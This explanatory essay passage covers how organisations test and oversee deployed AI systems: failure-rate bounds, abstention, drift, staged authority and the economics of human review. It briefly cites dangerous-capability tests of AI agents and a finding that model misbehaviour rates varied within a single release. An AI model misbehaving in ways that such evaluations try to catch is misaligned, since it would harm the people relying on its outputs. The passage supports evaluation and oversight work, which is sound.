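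Replaying old requests is still a good method for an organisation that keeps them, provided it has permission to use them and connects the model to realistic tools.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system handles 300 representative cases without a failure. Its failure rate may still not be zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

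(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With no failures in 300 trials, the limit is about 1%, and with none in 3,000 it is about 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this calculation to an AI system that translates ordinary English into a formal language for engineering designs. The system eventually produced a valid result in all 604 test cases, so its failure rate is probably below about 0.5%. According to the paper, this estimate applies only to cases like those in the test.

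The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for a rare type of case. If only six of the bank's 300 test applications involved parental leave, and the system got all six right, the limit for that group would still be 39%. To lower it to 5%, the bank would need to test 59 such applications without a failure.

Repeated testing can also make a clean record misleading. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If developers make ten changes that don't help and run a new set of 300 cases after each, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40%, so they need to report the failed runs as well.

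The number of times people will use the system matters too. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of at least one failure in the next 300 cases is 95%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for tests of whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task. In these tests, a clean record means that the agent never succeeded.

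In their example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. If any failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, this record gives 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same conclusion for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in real use than in the test.

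### Letting the system abstain

A system can be more accurate if it gives no answer in some cases and passes them to a person. Epic's second version does this to a limited extent. Hospitals follow the company's advice to ignore the system's scores in the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't available, because those scores are unreliable.

The drawback is that some patients meet the criteria for sepsis before they have a usable score. In the four health systems, these patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures. At Michigan, where the share was highest, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 0.7). An organisation should therefore ask how often a system abstains, and on which cases, as well as how accurate its answers are.

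A rule about a missing blood count is easy to check and doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which can be high on unfamiliar cases. The bank could similarly send any application with a sudden fall in income to an officer. It would have to give the officer enough time to read the letters, and the rule would still miss some unusual applications.

### Watching for drift

A test measures a system's performance at one time. The cases the system handles can later change (distribution shift), and its performance can drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, which usually goes unstated.

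*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured a sudden change in the first version's alerts when COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before each health system's first case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

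The study didn't measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were more seriously ill, and more of them may have needed attention. But a hospital can count alerts immediately, whereas it has to wait for diagnoses to check their accuracy, so a sudden change in the number is a good reason to look more closely.

Drift can also be slow. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively little drift between 2016 and 2019 in a system that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The paper still recommends regular audits, partly because other health systems may change faster.

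When staff act on a model's warnings and prevent illness, the model's performance can seem to have drifted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. If staff prevent 20 of those illnesses, the records will show only 20 true alarms, and the positive predictive value will seem to have fallen from 40% to 20%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem and addresses it with causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what would have happened under different treatment.

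The bank can't measure how many of its refusals are mistakes unless it lends to some of the applicants its model would refuse. It could approve a random sample of them and see how many default. Some of these loans would lose money, so the bank should keep the sample small and exclude the riskiest applicants.

### Widening authority in stages

An organisation doesn't have to choose between leaving a system unused and giving it full control. At the bank, the model could gain authority in steps:

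1. It scores applications silently, and the bank compares its scores with what happens later.
2. Officers see its recommendations but make every decision.
3. It takes actions that are cheap to undo, such as sorting applications or asking for a missing document.
4. It approves small loans without an officer, up to a fixed total.

Dutta and colleagues did the first of these with Epic's model. For more than five months it scored patients in real time, but clinicians did not see the results. A silent trial like this can reveal problems that tests on past records miss. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that those tests can't show whether the information a model needs will be available when staff need a prediction. However, silent trials can't show how people will respond to the alarms.

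The failure-rate limit helps an organisation decide how large the next step should be. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. If the system then makes 1,000 decisions and each mistake costs £5,000, the organisation should be prepared to lose about £50,000. If each mistake can be undone for £50, the possible loss is about £500, so the organisation should start with reversible actions.

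An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake. The Australian government could have cancelled a Robodebt demand at any time, but many people paid without appealing. Staff also need to be able to withdraw a system's authority quickly, as Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts.

### When is a case worth checking?

Since checking every output is expensive, a simple rule is to check a case when

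catch rate × error rate × loss > cost of checking.

The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer would find and correct. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the system is wrong in 1% of cases and an error costs £5,000, a check is worth 0.6 × 0.01 × £5,000 = £30. That pays for 45 minutes of a reviewer's time at £40 an hour. If an error costs only £500, a check is worth £3, or less than five minutes.

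The error rate should be the one for the type of case being checked. If the bank's model is wrong about 10% of applicants whose income has recently fallen, a check on one of them is worth £300. When a test finds no errors, using the test's upper limit for the error rate is safer than assuming a rate of zero, which would make every check look worthless. The bank can measure the catch rate by putting known errors among the cases its officers review and counting how many they correct.

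The rule leaves out correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If this happens to 2% of correct outputs and each change costs £500, the average cost per output is 0.99 × 0.02 × £500 = £9.90, which reduces the value of the check from £30 to about £20. If each change costs £5,000, the average cost is £99, and the review does more harm than good even if it takes no time.

The rule also leaves out delay, and it leaves out harm to other people unless the organisation includes that in the loss. A wrongly refused applicant may lose far more than the bank does. The rule also omits the value of what a check reveals about the system's error rate. Even when a check isn't worthwhile under the rule, the bank should check a few random cases, because otherwise it won't notice when the error rate changes.

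### What testing cannot cover

Testers can't write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of. Random sampling can pick up such situations, but it often misses rare ones. A situation that occurs in one case in 1,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from a sample of 300 cases.

Testers can estimate the chance that the next case will produce a new kind of failure. A method from 1953 bases the estimate on the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 300 test cases have revealed 12 kinds of failure, nine of which appeared only once, the chance is about 9/300, or 3%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a related method that puts an upper limit on this chance. Testers can check the limit after every case and stop when it is low enough, without making it less reliable.

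Li and colleagues tried their method on records of people using AI agents to write software, after sorting the failures in those records into 538 kinds. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using a cheaper, imperfect way to label failures reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

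The method treats all failures as equally serious. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in any test could do unlimited damage. An organisation therefore has to limit the damage a system can do, for example by capping the payments it can make or denying it access to records it doesn't need.

A test may also stop applying because the system has changed. Suppliers update general-purpose models, and organisations change the instructions and tools they give them. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the release of a single model than between successive models. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the model's standing instructions, so keeping the same model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

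The bank can ask its supplier to keep the system on one version, and repeat its tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Repeating the tests takes less work than running them the first time, because the bank already knows the right answers. It should add recent applications each time, since the old ones don't test how the system handles a new kind of loan or a change in the law.
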